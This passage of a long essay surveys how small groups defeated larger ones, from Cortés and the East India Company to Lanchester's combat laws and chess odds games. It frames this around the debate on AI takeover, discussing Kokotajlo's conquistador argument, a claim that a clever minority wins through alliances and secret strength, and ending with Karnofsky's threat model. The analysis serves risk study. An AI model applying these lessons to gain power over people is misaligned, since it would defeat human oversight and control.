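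### The expeditions that failed

Kokotajlo considers and rejects the possibility that he picked three unusual successes. He had not heard of Albuquerque when he began the post, but he predicted from Cortés and Pizarro that he would find similar stories from the same period, and then found one. He also denies that the conquistadors had many failures and only a few successes. The successful prediction is some evidence for his view, but searching for another successful conqueror can't reveal how many failed.

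There were quite a few:

- Pánfilo de Narváez, who had landed in Mexico to arrest Cortés, took several hundred men into Florida in 1528. Only four are known to have survived.
- Pedro de Alvarado, one of Cortés's captains, led an expedition to Ecuador in 1534. Many of his people died crossing the snowbound Andes, and he found that another Spaniard had already claimed Quito.
- The Welsers, a German banking family, governed Venezuela from 1528 to 1556 but failed to establish a lasting colony.
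- In Guatemala, the Kaqchikel Maya first helped the Spaniards and then fought two uprisings against them.
- Spaniards founded a small settlement near the James River in Virginia in 1570. The New York Review of Books recounts how Paquiquineo, their Indigenous translator, led a revolt that killed all but one of them, after which Philip II of Spain cancelled further exploration of that coast.

These failures differ as evidence, since Alvarado lost partly to other Spaniards and Spain did eventually control Guatemala. But they change what we can infer from the successes. If 20 expeditions arrived and each had only a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one would succeed would be about 88%. An empire facing a long series of expeditions could therefore be in great danger even if each one would probably fail.

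Kokotajlo would reply that the Aztec and Inca empires were the two largest in the Americas, and both fell. Counting empires is the right way to judge how safe such empires were. To judge whether a particular small force would win, we need to count expeditions, and nobody has compiled a full list of them with their sizes and aims. Which count applies to AI depends on whether people would prevent other systems from making further attempts after one failed takeover.

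The failures also suggest that small forces did best where a large political system already existed and many people inside it wanted to change who ran it. A critic who replied to Kokotajlo's predictions points out that the Spaniards did much worse against the Maya, who had no single empire to capture, and that the Portuguese achieved little in China or Japan. Florida and Virginia had no emperor to take hostage and no network of resentful tributaries large enough to supply an army of 60,000.

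### Joining a coalition and taking it over

The two sides at the siege of Tenochtitlan were roughly equal in size. Cortés's success therefore shows that a group with a thousandth of its enemy's power can help a large coalition win a war it might not otherwise have won, not that such a group can win alone. Kokotajlo partly agrees, since he thinks diplomacy explains much of the success. But he credits the Spaniards with most of the skill, while Hassig and Restall attribute much more of it to the local allies who recruited them.

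Allies also paid attention to who was winning. In late June 1521 the defenders captured and executed 68 Spaniards, and tens of thousands of Indigenous attackers went home. They returned in July when the Mexica were losing ground. Xochimilco and some of the Otomí, both subjects of Tenochtitlan, changed sides during the siege. *Cortes Wins New Indian Allies* (Fitch, 2004) reproduces Cortés's report that they apologised for taking so long. Such support can grow quickly because each new ally makes victory look more likely to the next, but it can disappear just as fast.

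Winning the war also did not by itself put the Spaniards in charge. Restall counts another 26 years of military campaigns in and around the former empire, in which Indigenous soldiers still outnumbered the Spaniards they fought alongside. During those years more Spaniards arrived, epidemics killed many of their potential rivals, and allied cities lost much of the independence they had expected to keep. The Tlaxcalans could probably have destroyed Cortés in September 1519, and perhaps also in July 1520, when he came back to them wounded. Each time they had good reasons to keep him alive, and by the time Spanish rule had become a greater threat to them than the Mexica, it was much harder to remove.

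## How institutions and the spread of technology shaped later conquests

The Spaniards in Mexico and Peru could replace their losses because they had ships that crossed the Atlantic. No American empire had such ships, and the conquests themselves don't explain why. They were also only the beginning. Europe covers about 8% of the world's land, but between 1492 and 1914 Europeans conquered or colonised more than 80% of it, according to Caltech's *Why Did Western Europe Dominate the Globe?*

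Few people in the age of the Vikings would have predicted Europe's later dominance. Western Europe was then poor and politically weak, and its main long-distance trade was in slaves, as the economic historian Philip Hoffman points out in Caltech Magazine's *The Power of Gunpowder* (2016). Explanations of what changed differ partly in how far back they start. Some begin with the plants and animals available at the end of the last ice age, and others with the invention of cannon. One critic thinks Europe was much less dominant before the nineteenth century than most people assume.

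### A head start from geography

The geographer Jared Diamond (1997), in *Why Did Human History Unfold Differently On Different Continents*, starts his explanation with farming. Eurasia had more wild plants and animals that people could domesticate than any other continent. The Americas had lost most of their large mammals by about 13,000 years ago, leaving the llama and alpaca as the only large domestic animals. Farmers and herders typically live ten to a hundred times as densely as hunter-gatherers, and their surplus food can support smiths, clerks and soldiers. Crowded people living beside livestock also caught new diseases and developed some resistance to them. On Diamond's account, European guns, ships, governments and germs resulted largely from these differences.

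He adds that Eurasia stretches from east to west, so crops could spread a long way without a large change in climate or day length. In the Americas, which stretch from north to south, turkeys never spread from Mexico to the Andes, or llamas from the Andes to Mexico.

In *Geography is not destiny* (2024), Chira, Gray and Botero tested Diamond's idea about the axes of the continents. They compared 1,094 traditional societies with their neighbours on traits such as housing, property rules and ways of getting food. Societies separated by large differences in temperature or rainfall were less likely to share traits, as Diamond assumed, although the difficulty of travel mattered more. Chira and colleagues then measured these barriers around 16 areas where people first domesticated plants or animals. The barriers were not consistently lower around the Eurasian areas than around the others, either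 today or in reconstructions of the climate 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 years ago.

This is good evidence against the axis argument, but not against Diamond's argument about the number of useful species, which is harder to test. The fact that nobody domesticated the zebra doesn't prove that nobody could have. Diamond's best evidence is that modern breeders, with all their advantages, have domesticated no important large animals beyond those domesticated in ancient times.

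Even if he is right, his account explains why the conquerors came from Eurasia but not why they came from its western edge. India, China and the Ottoman Empire also had wheat, horses, smallpox and gunpowder in 1500.

### War, taxes and practice

In *Is The Military Revolution Dead Yet?*, the historian Geoffrey Parker (2022) argues that Europeans pulled ahead by changing how they fought. He lists four developments on land: cannon that could smash walls (1430s), fortresses that could resist them (1520s), larger field armies (1540s), and infantry firing muskets in volleys (1590s). Each change forced opponents to respond. Parker also stresses ships that could carry heavy guns on long voyages. By 1775, he says, these changes had let relatively small groups of Europeans take control of more than a third of the world's land.

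Other parts of the world fought constantly too, so competition can't be the whole answer. In *Why Was It Europeans Who Conquered the World?*, Hoffman (2012) built a model of when war leads to better weapons. He treats war as a tournament in which a ruler who spends more has a better chance of winning.

Suppose two kings fight over a prize worth 100. Each chooses how many units of military strength to buy, and his chance of winning is his share of the combined total. The price of a unit includes the political trouble of raising taxes, so it is lower for a king whose subjects put up with taxes than for one whose nobles revolt at every new tax. Each king must also pay 10 to have an army at all.

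- If a unit costs each king 1, each does best by buying 25. They win equally often, and each gains 15 on average (50 from the prize, minus 25 for strength and 10 for having an army).
- If the second king has to pay 3 per unit, the best choices are about 19 units for the first king and 6 for the second. The second king wins only a quarter of the time, and after paying for his 6 units he has about 6 left. That doesn't cover the 10 for having an army, so he stays out of the war.

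Evenly matched kings therefore keep fighting and spending, while very unevenly matched kings stay at peace. Spending matters because armies learn by doing. If each unit of strength had a 1% chance of producing a useful improvement, ten wars between the evenly matched kings would produce about five improvements, and peace would produce none.

For this to improve guns in particular, rulers must also fight enemies against whom guns are useful, and be able to adopt each other's improvements. Hoffman thinks western Europe was the only region that met all these conditions for centuries. China was usually one large empire whose most dangerous enemies were horsemen from the steppe, and early guns did little against them. Japan improved its firearms quickly during its civil wars, then largely stopped after a single ruling family ended the wars. Indian rulers fought often but had trouble raising taxes.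 In his 2015 book, *Why Did Europe Conquer the World?*, Hoffman estimates that a French infantryman could fire about ten times as fast in 1750 as in 1600, an improvement of around 1.5% a year at a time when most kinds of work hardly became more productive.

Hoffman's model explains several regions at once, which most explanations don't. But he chose its conditions already knowing who had won, and nobody can measure what glory was worth to a king. A lead in gunpowder weapons also helps a conqueror only until others can buy or copy them.

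### How weak Europeans were overseas

The political scientist J. C. Sharman argues in *Myths of military revolution* that Parker's revolution had almost nothing to do with early European expansion. Huge armies and massed volleys belonged to war inside Europe, whereas overseas expeditions usually had a few hundred men. Sharman thinks they succeeded by finding local allies and, above all, by deferring to rulers who were too strong to fight. European merchants traded in Mughal India and China because the local governments let them.

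When Europeans fought strong opponents, they often lost. King Sebastian of Portugal died in Morocco in 1578 along with much of his army. The Dutch surrendered their main fort on Taiwan to the Chinese commander Koxinga in 1662, and Omani forces took Mombasa from the Portuguese in 1698. According to a review of Sharman's 2019 book *Empires of the Weak* in the Asian Review of Books, he considers even the eventual European victory largely illusory.

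The land figures support part of his case. If Europeans held about a third of the world's land in 1775 and more than 80% by 1914, over half of their expansion came after 1775, much of it with steamships, railways and factory-made rifles. The earlier third included Siberia, which had few people, and large parts of the Americas, where epidemics had killed most of the inhabitants. European territory in 1775 is therefore a poor guide to how Europeans would have done against the Ottomans or the Chinese. Parker now describes the military changes as short bursts within a longer evolution. This helps answer critics who said that no revolution lasts three centuries, but it doesn't answer the objection that the new armies stayed in Europe.

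Sharman goes too far, though, if he means that Europeans had no important advantage before industrialization. Albuquerque's ships gave him one, and by the 1790s one group of Europeans in India had more money for war than any Indian state.

### The East India Company

The English East India Company was a trading business with shareholders in London. It won its first great victory, at Plassey in Bengal in 1757, more by making a deal than by fighting better. Robert Clive had about 3,000 men, most of them Indian, against an army of perhaps 50,000, but he had promised the throne of Bengal to one of the enemy's commanders, Mir Jafar, who kept his troops out of the battle. One Indian historian called Plassey "a transaction, not a battle". Eight years later the Mughal emperor gave the Company the right to collect Bengal's taxes.

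*Rethinking the Origins of British India* (Roy, 2010) argues that those taxes largely explain what followed. The Mughal Empire had broken up, and its successor states were fighting one another and running out of money. Many rulers paid their commanders with land or the right to keep local taxes, so every war left the ruler with less to spend on the next. The Company was the only major power that increased its revenue while fighting.

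A small difference of this kind compounds over repeated wars. If two states start with equal revenue, and one loses 10% of its revenue in each war while the other gains 10%, the second will have 2.7 times the revenue of the first after five wars, even if neither has won a battle outright.

The East India Company was lucky to hold fertile land. Fields on the Ganges floodplain may have yielded up to four times as much as those in the dry interior, where several of its rivals were based. But earlier rulers of Bengal had held the same floodplain and still lost, so good land was not enough. In *The Permanent Settlement and the Emergence of a British State*, Roy (2023) gives equal weight to the Company's arrangement with landlords. He calls the Permanent Settlement of 1793 its first major institutional reform. The Company permanently fixed the tax on each estate and let landlords sell or inherit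 their rights. In return, landlords had to pay on time and accept Company rule. The Company auctioned the estates of those who failed to pay.

The money paid for a large standing army. By the early nineteenth century it had more than 150,000 soldiers, nearly all of them Indians trained in European drill by a small number of European officers. The Company's rivals relied more and more on mercenaries, but they had plenty of modern weapons and advice. Indian rulers hired so many European soldiers that Roy sees no clear line between European and Indian military knowledge by the late eighteenth century. Mysore, in the south, cast its own iron cannon under European supervision, and in 1780 it destroyed a Company force at Pollilur. The Company pulled ahead during the same decades in which the two sides' weapons and methods were becoming more alike, which is strong evidence that finance mattered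 more than technology in India.

Credit also helped the Company. *Open* magazine's review of a later book by Roy describes how Indian merchants moved their money to the Company's ports to escape war, and how bankers in Benares backed the Company because they feared the collapse of the state more than British rule. According to *State Capacity and the Economic History of Colonial India* (2018), the colonial state centralised its finances and raised money by selling public debt. But as Roy pointed out in 2010, bankers prefer to lend to governments that look likely to survive, so their support may have been as much a result of the Company's success as a cause.

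The Company also never faced all its opponents at once. In the Third Mysore War of 1790–92, two of the largest Indian powers, the Marathas and Hyderabad, joined it against Mysore. *Myopia or strategic behavior?* (Oak and Swamy, 2012) studies the negotiations and argues that the two powers acted strategically, though historians have usually put their choice down to short-sightedness. Mysore was a dangerous neighbour, and in 1784 the British parliament had limited the Company's freedom to start wars, which made its promises easier to believe and so helped it find allies.

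Those allies did badly in the end. The Company finally defeated Mysore in 1799 and had broken Maratha power by 1818. The allies may still have judged their situation in 1790 correctly, much as the Tlaxcalans did when they sided with Cortés, and simply been unable to tell how little the law would restrain later governors. By then Indians supplied most of the Company's soldiers, taxes and loans, so it is misleading to picture the conquest as a few thousand Britons against a subcontinent.

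### The Mongols and the Manchus

China's conquerors show that a small population could defeat a large one without oceangoing ships or public debt. When Genghis Khan united the Mongols in 1206, they numbered perhaps a million, while the states that ruled China had more than 100 million subjects. He broke up the old tribes and put their members into units of ten, a hundred and a thousand, so that soldiers depended on their unit and its commander instead of their clan. Nearly every adult man could ride and shoot, and because each had several horses, they could travel faster than any army China could send after them.

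The Mongols' mobility worked well on open plains but badly against walls and rivers. They took until 1234 to conquer northern China and until 1279 to conquer the south, and by then they had recruited many of the people they had defeated. Chinese sailors manned their river fleets. At Xiangyang, a fortress city that held out for about five years, engineers from the Middle East built stone-throwing machines for the Mongols that were larger than any the defenders had seen. The city's commander surrendered in 1273, changed sides and helped persuade other southern commanders to do the same.

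The Manchus were probably no more numerous. In 1626 Ming forces used European-style cannon to drive them back from the town of Ningyuan. Within five years the Manchus were casting similar cannon with the help of captured Chinese craftsmen, and in 1633 Ming officers defected to them with trained gunners. The Manchus organised their followers into large units called banners, and added separate Mongol and Chinese banners as more people joined. After Chinese rebels took Beijing in 1644, a Ming general let the Manchus through the Great Wall to fight the rebels. Most of the soldiers who then conquered southern China for the Manchus were Chinese.

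Ibn Khaldun would have attributed both peoples' success to their solidarity, which probably mattered most at the start, when they had to hold together against much richer enemies. But solidarity can't fully explain their conquests. The Ming state had run out of money and lost its capital to its own subjects before the Manchus arrived, and a million people, however cohesive, could hardly have garrisoned China alone. The most valuable skill of both peoples may have been getting outsiders to serve them.

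### When the other side gets the weapons

If conquerors win because they have better weapons, their advantage should shrink as the weapons spread. The Mapuche of southern Chile show how fast this can happen. In 1553, Mapuche forces killed the Spanish governor, Pedro de Valdivia, in battle. Their leader, Lautaro, had once looked after Valdivia's horses. Within a few decades the Mapuche were breeding horses and fighting as cavalry. By 1604 they had driven the Spaniards out of their mainland towns south of the Biobío River, and in 1641 Spain accepted the river as a frontier.

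The Mapuche also had no emperor for the Spanish to take hostage, so horses were not their only advantage over the Incas. They stayed independent until the Chilean army, with modern rifles, railways and the telegraph, occupied their land between the 1860s and 1883. Rifles were harder for the Mapuche to adopt than horses, which they could breed once they had a few.

Emperor Menelik II of Ethiopia bought tens of thousands of rifles from European suppliers, including the Italians, who later invaded. At Adwa on 1 March 1896, about 100,000 Ethiopians fought fewer than 18,000 soldiers under Italian command, whose columns had lost touch with one another in the hills. Around 6,000 soldiers on the Italian side were killed, and Italy recognised Ethiopia's independence that October. Modern rifles let Menelik take advantage of his greater numbers, but he also had to persuade rival regional lords to bring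 their armies and then feed them all. Food was running short by the time of the battle, and he might soon have had to withdraw.

Imported rifles had closed the gap in weapons between Ethiopia and Italy in the 1890s, but a wider one had opened by 1935, when Italy invaded again with aircraft, tanks and poison gas. Ethiopia still had no arms industry and little money to buy such weapons, and Italy occupied the country until 1941.

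Japan went further because it also acquired the means to pay for weapons and eventually to make them. American warships arrived in 1853 to demand access to its ports, and a new government took power in 1868. It introduced conscription and a national land tax payable in cash in 1873, founded a central bank in 1882 and hired French and then German officers to train its army. Japan defeated China in 1895 and Russia in 1905. Yet British shipyards had built all six of the modern battleships Japan had at the start of the war with Russia, and loans from London and New York paid for much of that war. Japan launched its first home-built battleship only in 1906, more than half a century after the Americans arrived.

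| | Spread within a few decades | Came slowly or not at all | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mapuche | Horses, cavalry tactics | Production of guns and powder | Independent until the 1880s |
| Mysore | Muskets, cannon, European officers | Revenue to match the Company's | Defeated in 1799 |
| Ethiopia | Rifles, artillery | Arms industry, public finance | Won in 1896, occupied 1936–41 |
| Japan | Rifles, warships, foreign training | Heavy industry | Defeated China and Russia |

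Weapons spread fastest because rulers can buy them. An effective officer corps takes longer, since an army must train officers and then promote them for skill instead of birth. Industry and public finance are slower still, because a shipyard needs steelworks and engineers, and a government can borrow cheaply only after people have learned to trust it. Japan made these changes in fifty years, which was exceptionally quick, partly because before 1853 it already had many people who could read, experienced officials and merchants used to credit. Distance from Europe and the rivalry of the great powers also gave Japan time, which Mysore lacked because it bordered the East India Company's territory.

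### Claims about inborn intelligence

The figures in Richard Lynn and Tatu Vanhanen's *IQ and the Wealth of Nations* (2002) can't establish that Europeans are born more intelligent. People who explain European conquest that way cite these figures more often than any others.

Lynn and Vanhanen listed average IQs for 185 countries but had test results for only 81, and they estimated the rest from neighbouring countries. Some of the results came from small or unsuitable groups. Their figure of 59 for Equatorial Guinea came from children in a Spanish home for people with developmental disabilities. In a 2010 review, Jelte Wicherts, Conor Dolan and Han van der Maas found that Lynn had selected African studies unsystematically. They estimated the average IQ in sub-Saharan Africa at about 82, whereas he had put it below 70, and they doubted that the tests measured the same thing there as in Europe.

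Even accurate scores would not settle the matter, because they also depend on schooling, health and familiarity with tests. In many countries average scores rose by about three points a decade during the twentieth century, which is far too fast for genetic change. Richer countries can afford better schools and healthier childhoods, so wealth can cause the score gaps that are used to explain it. Twentieth-century tests also provide no measurements of people who lived in 1500. Diamond rejects these explanations too, but he also has no measurements to support his own impression that New Guineans are smarter than Westerners.

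In *Reversal of Fortune*, Daron Acemoglu, Simon Johnson and James Robinson (2002) found that former European colonies that were richer in 1500, judged by urbanization and population density, tend to be poorer now. A colony with an urban share 10 percentage points lower than another's in 1500 typically has about twice the income per person today. They argue that Europeans set up institutions to extract wealth where they found many people to tax or put to work, but settled in large numbers and protected their own property where they found few, which led to higher incomes once industry arrived.

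Edward Glaeser and colleagues objected in 2004 that settlers brought education and skills as well as institutions, and that education and skills may have done more for growth. In 2014, Areendam Chanda, Justin Cook and Louis Putterman raised a second objection after tracing where the ancestors of each country's present population had lived in 1500. The reversal disappears when measured by ancestry instead of by place. Although places changed rank, the descendants of people from technologically advanced societies generally stayed ahead. The United States, for example, is rich today, but most of its people descend from Europeans, Africans and others who arrived after 1500.

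This makes *Reversal of Fortune* weak evidence against the claim about inborn intelligence. It doesn't support the claim either, because migrants also brought their languages, skills, money and legal privileges, and passed these on to their children.

Reversals within the same population are much better evidence. China was probably the most technically advanced country in the world in the eleventh century. It lost easily to Britain in 1842 and was among the poorest countries in 1950, but it is now the largest manufacturer. In about two generations, Japan went from being unable to keep out a few American ships to defeating Russia. Korea had one population until 1945, and the South is now more than twenty times as rich per person as the North. Even if a population had an inborn advantage all along and merely lacked the opportunity to use it, opportunity would explain who won and when, and people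 could say the same of any population that happened to be behind.

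## How far quality can make up for numbers

These conquests show that a smaller side can win, but not how much better it has to be. To measure that, researchers need contests where they can count both sides and see who wins. Such contests include recorded battles, staged fights between ants, and chess games in which the stronger player starts with fewer pieces.

### Lanchester's laws

In 1916 the English engineer Frederick Lanchester published two formulas for the strength of a fighting force. In both, quality means how fast one fighter puts enemies out of action, so it includes weapons and training. The formulas differ in their assumptions about how many people can fight at once.

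Suppose Blue has B fighters of quality b, and Red has R fighters of quality r. They meet in a narrow pass with room for only L fighters from each side.

1. Each minute, Blue loses r × L fighters and Red loses b × L.
2. Red therefore loses b/r fighters for each one Blue loses, however many people are waiting behind.
3. At that rate, Blue must lose R × r/b fighters to wipe out Red. Blue has enough if B is greater than R × r/b, which is the same as b × B being greater than r × R.

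This is the linear law, in which strength is quality × number.

Now suppose they meet on an open plain, where everyone has a gun and a clear view of the enemy.

1. Each minute, Blue loses r × R fighters and Red loses b × B, because everyone fires.
2. Over a very short time t, B falls by r × R × t. When a number falls slightly, its square falls by about twice the number times the change, so b × B² falls by 2 × b × r × B × R × t.
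3. By the same reasoning, r × R² falls by exactly the same amount.
4. The gap between b × B² and r × R² therefore never changes, and the side that starts with the larger figure still has fighters when the other has none.

This is the square law, in which strength is quality × number². To match its enemy, a side outnumbered three to one needs 3 times the enemy's quality under the linear law and 9 times under the square law. On the plain, the larger side fires three times as many shots, and the smaller side has to spread its fire over three times as many people.

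For example, 100 fighters of quality 5 would beat 300 of quality 1 in the pass and have 40 left. On the plain they would all die, and 200 of their enemies would survive. But if they could fight the 300 one group of 100 at a time, they would win even on the plain, with about 63 left. MacKay (2005), in *Lanchester combat models*, therefore advises a skilled minority to avoid a general melee and fight parts of the enemy force separately. The advantage of numbers also depends on coordination, since 300 people who arrive in three groups have only a third of the strength of 300 who arrive together.

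*Fight the power* (Johnson and MacKay, 2015) illustrates the difference with two fights in what is now Wyoming. In 1866 the Sioux leader Crazy Horse and about 2,000 warriors surrounded 81 American cavalrymen and killed them all. The next year he led about 1,000 warriors against 26 soldiers and a few armed civilians inside a ring of wagons. The warriors came up a narrow ravine, where those in front blocked the aim of those behind, and they withdrew after several hours. The soldiers also had new breech-loading rifles, so the ravine was not the only reason the attack failed.

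The square law also makes ganging up much safer for each attacker. Suppose a group outnumbers equally skilled enemies by three to one and fights until it has killed them all. Each attacker has a 1 in 3 chance of dying under the linear law, but only about 1 in 18 under the square law. Johnson and MacKay think most lethal fighting in human prehistory consisted of raids by many people on a few.

### How well the laws fit real battles

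Analysts still apply Lanchester's equations, including to the war in Ukraine, according to *The Wiener Path Integral Interpretation of the 3:1 Combat Rule* (2025). But battle records give the square law little support. Although an early analysis of Iwo Jima seemed to confirm it, Johnson and MacKay report that later studies of land and air battles usually found something closer to the linear law. An outnumbered force can take cover or retreat to a place where only part of the enemy can reach it.

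MacKay also describes a general formula in which strength is quality times number raised to some power. Researchers have found very different powers for different battles, so the formula is nearly useless for predicting the next one. One analysis of a range of battles implies a power of about 0.7. If that were right, a side outnumbered three to one would need only about 2.2 times its opponent's quality to match it in strength.

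In *Model Selection in Historical Research Using Approximate Bayesian Computation*, Rubio-Campillo (2016) compared four models with the casualties in over a thousand battles between 1620 and 1905. He ran each model a million times for each of four periods and kept the 500 runs closest to the records. None of the runs he kept used either of Lanchester's original laws. In the model that fitted best, the share of its soldiers that an army loses depends on the enemy's quality but not on the enemy's numbers, and the killing slows as soldiers tire.

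Taken literally, this would mean that having more soldiers doesn't reduce the share of them an army loses. Even so, it wouldn't show that numbers hardly matter in war.

 

Weak armies tend to avoid battle unless they hold a good position, so many battles that numbers would have decided were never fought and are missing from the record. In addition, Rubio-Campillo tested casualties rather than who won.

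In his best model, the army that lost the smaller share of its soldiers was typically about 2.4 times as effective per soldier as its opponent in the seventeenth century, but only about 1.6 times as effective after 1861. He thinks armies' training and tactics became more alike, so numbers mattered more. But he inferred quality from casualties, so his figures also include the effects of terrain, surprise and luck.

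### Omdurman

On 2 September 1898 an army under the British general Herbert Kitchener fought the forces of the Mahdist State, which ruled much of Sudan, on a plain near Omdurman.

| | Kitchener's army | Mahdist army |
|---|---|---|
| Soldiers | 25,800 | 35,000 to 50,000 |
| Killed | 47 or 48 | About 12,000 |
| Wounded | 382 | About 13,000 |
| Captured | None recorded | About 5,000 |

The Mahdists charged across open ground towards modern rifles, machine guns and artillery, while gunboats fired on them from the Nile. Kitchener's artillery opened fire at about 2,750 metres, and nobody in the first frontal attack got within 50 metres of his trenches.

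If the Mahdists had 50,000 men, they outnumbered Kitchener's force by 1.9 to one. To match them, his soldiers had to be 1.9 times as effective under the linear law and 3.8 times under the square law. The losses in killed and wounded imply that they were about 58 times as effective under the linear law and 85 times under the square law. Against soldiers that effective, the Mahdists would have needed about 1.5 million men to match him under the linear law and about 240,000 under the square law.

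The linear law may be the better guide, even though the ground was open. MacKay points out that a few vastly superior fighters facing a crowd always have plenty of targets, while the crowd can't make full use of its numbers. Most of the Mahdists never got close enough to do any damage.

This difference in quality did not come from inborn ability. About 17,600 of Kitchener's soldiers were Egyptian or Sudanese, and one brigade of 3,000, most of them Sudanese, held off some of the heaviest attacks until help arrived. The advantage also shrank without the big guns. About 400 British cavalrymen charged what they took for a few hundred men and found 2,500 more hidden in a dip in the ground. The cavalry drove them back but lost about 20 men, nearly half of all the deaths in Kitchener's army.

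### How armies use what they have

Technology explains much of Omdurman, but the Mahdists' tactics made Kitchener's guns far deadlier than they would otherwise have been. The political scientist Stephen Biddle thinks such choices are the most neglected cause of victory. According to The Dupuy Institute's *Are There Only Three Ways of Assessing Military Power?* (2016), his 2004 book *Military Power* divides explanations of victory into three kinds. They credit numbers, technology, or what he calls force employment, the tactics and doctrine with which armies use their soldiers and weapons.

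Biddle argues that by 1914 firepower had made it suicidal to move in large groups across open ground. Armies responded with what he calls the modern system. Soldiers spread out, use cover and advance in small groups while others fire to keep the enemy under cover. Defenders hold several lines, one behind another, and keep reserves. Armies that master these methods can survive long enough to use their numbers. Better weapons make other armies more vulnerable but have much less effect on these.

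According to the Ashbrook Center's *Transformation*, Biddle tested this on three battles that seemed to favour the rival explanations. In Operation Michael in 1918, Germany broke through the British trenches, although the weapons of the time had produced years of stalemate. In Operation Goodwood in 1944, the British failed to break out of Normandy despite their greater resources. The third was the American-led victory over Iraq in 1991. He then used statistics and computer simulations, and in every test force employment explained the outcomes better than numbers or technology.

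Lanchester's laws treat quality as a fixed number attached to each soldier, and Biddle's work is a good reason not to. The same rifle is far more effective against a crowd than against people behind walls. But force employment is hard to judge before a battle, and Biddle acknowledges that predictions based on it have a poor record. His theory also covers only conventional land war over territory.

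### Knights, swordsmen and ants

In *Complex battlefields favor strong soldiers over large armies in social animal warfare*, Lymbery, Webber and Didham (2023) varied the terrain while keeping the fighters the same, first in the computer game *Age of Empires II* and then with live ants.

*Ant warfare* (2023) describes battles in the game between nine strong knights and groups of weaker swordsmen. The knights could beat as many as 50 swordsmen on open ground, and as many as 70 when water barriers funnelled the swordsmen into narrow gaps. Lanchester's two laws would allow a larger change. If the open battles followed the square law exactly, each knight had about 31 times the quality of a swordsman, and nine knights could have beaten nearly 280 swordsmen in pure duels. The barriers made the knights harder to surround, but several swordsmen could presumably still attack one knight at once.

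In the live battles, Lymbery and colleagues put 20 Australian meat ants, each about 8 millimetres long, against 5 to 200 Argentine ants, about 2 millimetres long. Some battles took place in bare plastic containers and others in containers with narrow wooden strips glued to the floor. More meat ants died when they faced more opponents, but fewer died among the strips than in the bare containers.

Professional Pest Manager's *Ant Battles* reports that all the Argentine ants died in every battle, even when they outnumbered the meat ants ten to one. The experiment therefore supports the prediction about terrain but can't show how many Argentine ants it would take to win. Lymbery and colleagues suggest that clearing undergrowth may help invasive ants by creating open battlefields. This is plausible, though clearing land also harms native ants in other ways.

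### Chess with missing pieces

Chess allows a more precise measurement, because a player can give up a piece before the game starts, which is called giving odds. Chess ratings also put skill on a common scale. A player rated 200 points above an opponent should score about 76% of the available points.

In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal tested how far skill could make up for missing pieces by playing Stockfish, a chess program rated about 3,550. He put his own rating at about 1,100, more than 1,700 points below the best human's. When Stockfish played without its queen, he won nine games out of ten by avoiding big mistakes and trading pieces. When it played without two bishops, he won about half. But when it gave up only a rook, he needed about 50 games to get his first win. A rook starts in a corner and usually becomes useful late in the game, and by then Stockfish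 had often won back the lost material.

Stockfish was a poor choice for measuring what skill can overcome, because it chooses moves as if its opponent will play perfectly. Replies to *When do brains beat brawn in chess* on the forum LessWrong pointed out that a strong human would set traps and keep the position complicated. Developers have since trained versions of another program, Leela, to play this way when starting with missing pieces. In 2024, one of them started without a knight against the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman and won 14 games, drew two and lost two, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Fine tuning lc0 network for odds games* (2024).

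Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best chess players, has played the engine Leela at three odds. Leela drew a match of very fast games without its queen. It won 9.5 to 4.5 without a rook and 14 to 2 without a knight, as the grandmaster Larry Kaufman reports in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*. Nakamura's 12.5% score at knight odds was unusually high, since other players in the world's top 50 had scored only 4% in 80 games, according to figures in Guier's *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!* (2025).

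The results depend heavily on how long the human has to think. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) compares fast and slow games in which Leela started without a rook:

| | Fast games | Slow games |
|---|---|---|
| Human's time | Usually 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | 90 minutes, plus 30 seconds a move |
| Opponents' average rating | 2,714 | 2,166 |
| Leela's wins, draws and losses | 39, 11, 9 | 18, 8, 5 |
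| Rating that Leela's results imply | 2,909 | 2,321 |

The extra time was worth about 600 rating points to the humans. Leela still moved quickly in the slow games, so this measures the effect of giving only the humans more time to think. The figure may also partly reflect that many players in the slow games were teenagers whose ratings probably lagged behind their ability. Kaufman, who runs the programs, estimates that a human would need a rating of about 2,400 to match Leela in slow games at rook odds, and about 2,600 at knight odds. Those are the ratings of international masters and strong grandmasters, so most people who play chess would still lose with an extra rook and plenty of time.

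In March 2026 Kaufman offered $300 to the first strong titled player to beat Leela over 30 fast games when it gave up its queen for one of the human's knights. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that Leela scored over 86% in the first 300 games, in which most players had three minutes each. Kaufman then allowed an extra second per move, and Leela's results fell by more than 100 rating points. Practice may explain some of the fall, since many players had already faced Leela at the faster speed. The grandmaster Jeffery Xiong won the prize by 20 to 14, after losing more than he won on his first day. The runner-up lost by 32 to 25.

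Extra pieces are also worth more to stronger players, because part of chess skill is knowing how to turn a material advantage into a win. In a passage titotal quotes, Kaufman estimates that an extra knight is worth about 1,000 rating points to an international master but perhaps 50 to an average eight-year-old. Lanchester's laws leave out this effect because they treat quality and numbers as separate factors.

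### When the contest can change

Unlike a chess player, a weaker side in a real conflict can recruit from its opponent's forces, hide what it is doing or delay the fight until it is stronger. The Spaniards in Mexico recruited most of their army from their enemy's neighbours and subjects. One of the LessWrong replies argues that a clever side with few resources would usually cooperate, make alliances or gather strength in secret, so a test that begins with open war assumes that the clever side has already made a mistake. titotal, who wrote about chess because of the debate over AI systems that are few but smarter than people, agrees that secrets and betrayal favour the more intelligent side, but adds that the gap in resources could be far larger than a queen.

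The larger side can also change the contest. Germany forged British banknotes on a huge scale during the Second World War. Some LessWrong commenters discuss whether such a plan could wreck an economy, and one points out that a government could undo much of the damage by issuing new notes and using tax and bank records. At Omdurman, the Mahdists could have fought in the city's streets, where Kitchener's artillery would have been less useful. He hurried to occupy the city partly to stop them from retreating into it.

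Wars also end for reasons that casualty counts don't capture. French forces in Indochina inflicted roughly three times the losses they suffered between 1946 and 1954, but France withdrew. Its opponents were willing to accept much heavier losses for independence than French voters were for a distant colony. Lanchester's equations and chess both leave out this difference in willingness, since in the equations both sides fight until one has nobody left, and in chess both players want the same thing.

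## AI systems that outnumber people

Unlike a soldier, a trained AI system can be copied by anyone who has it, and the number of copies they can run depends on how many computers they have. Holden Karnofsky, then a co-head of the foundation Open Philanthropy, built a threat model on this fact in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), on his blog Cold Takes. A threat model is a specific account of how harm could come about, including who acts, by what means and against what defences.

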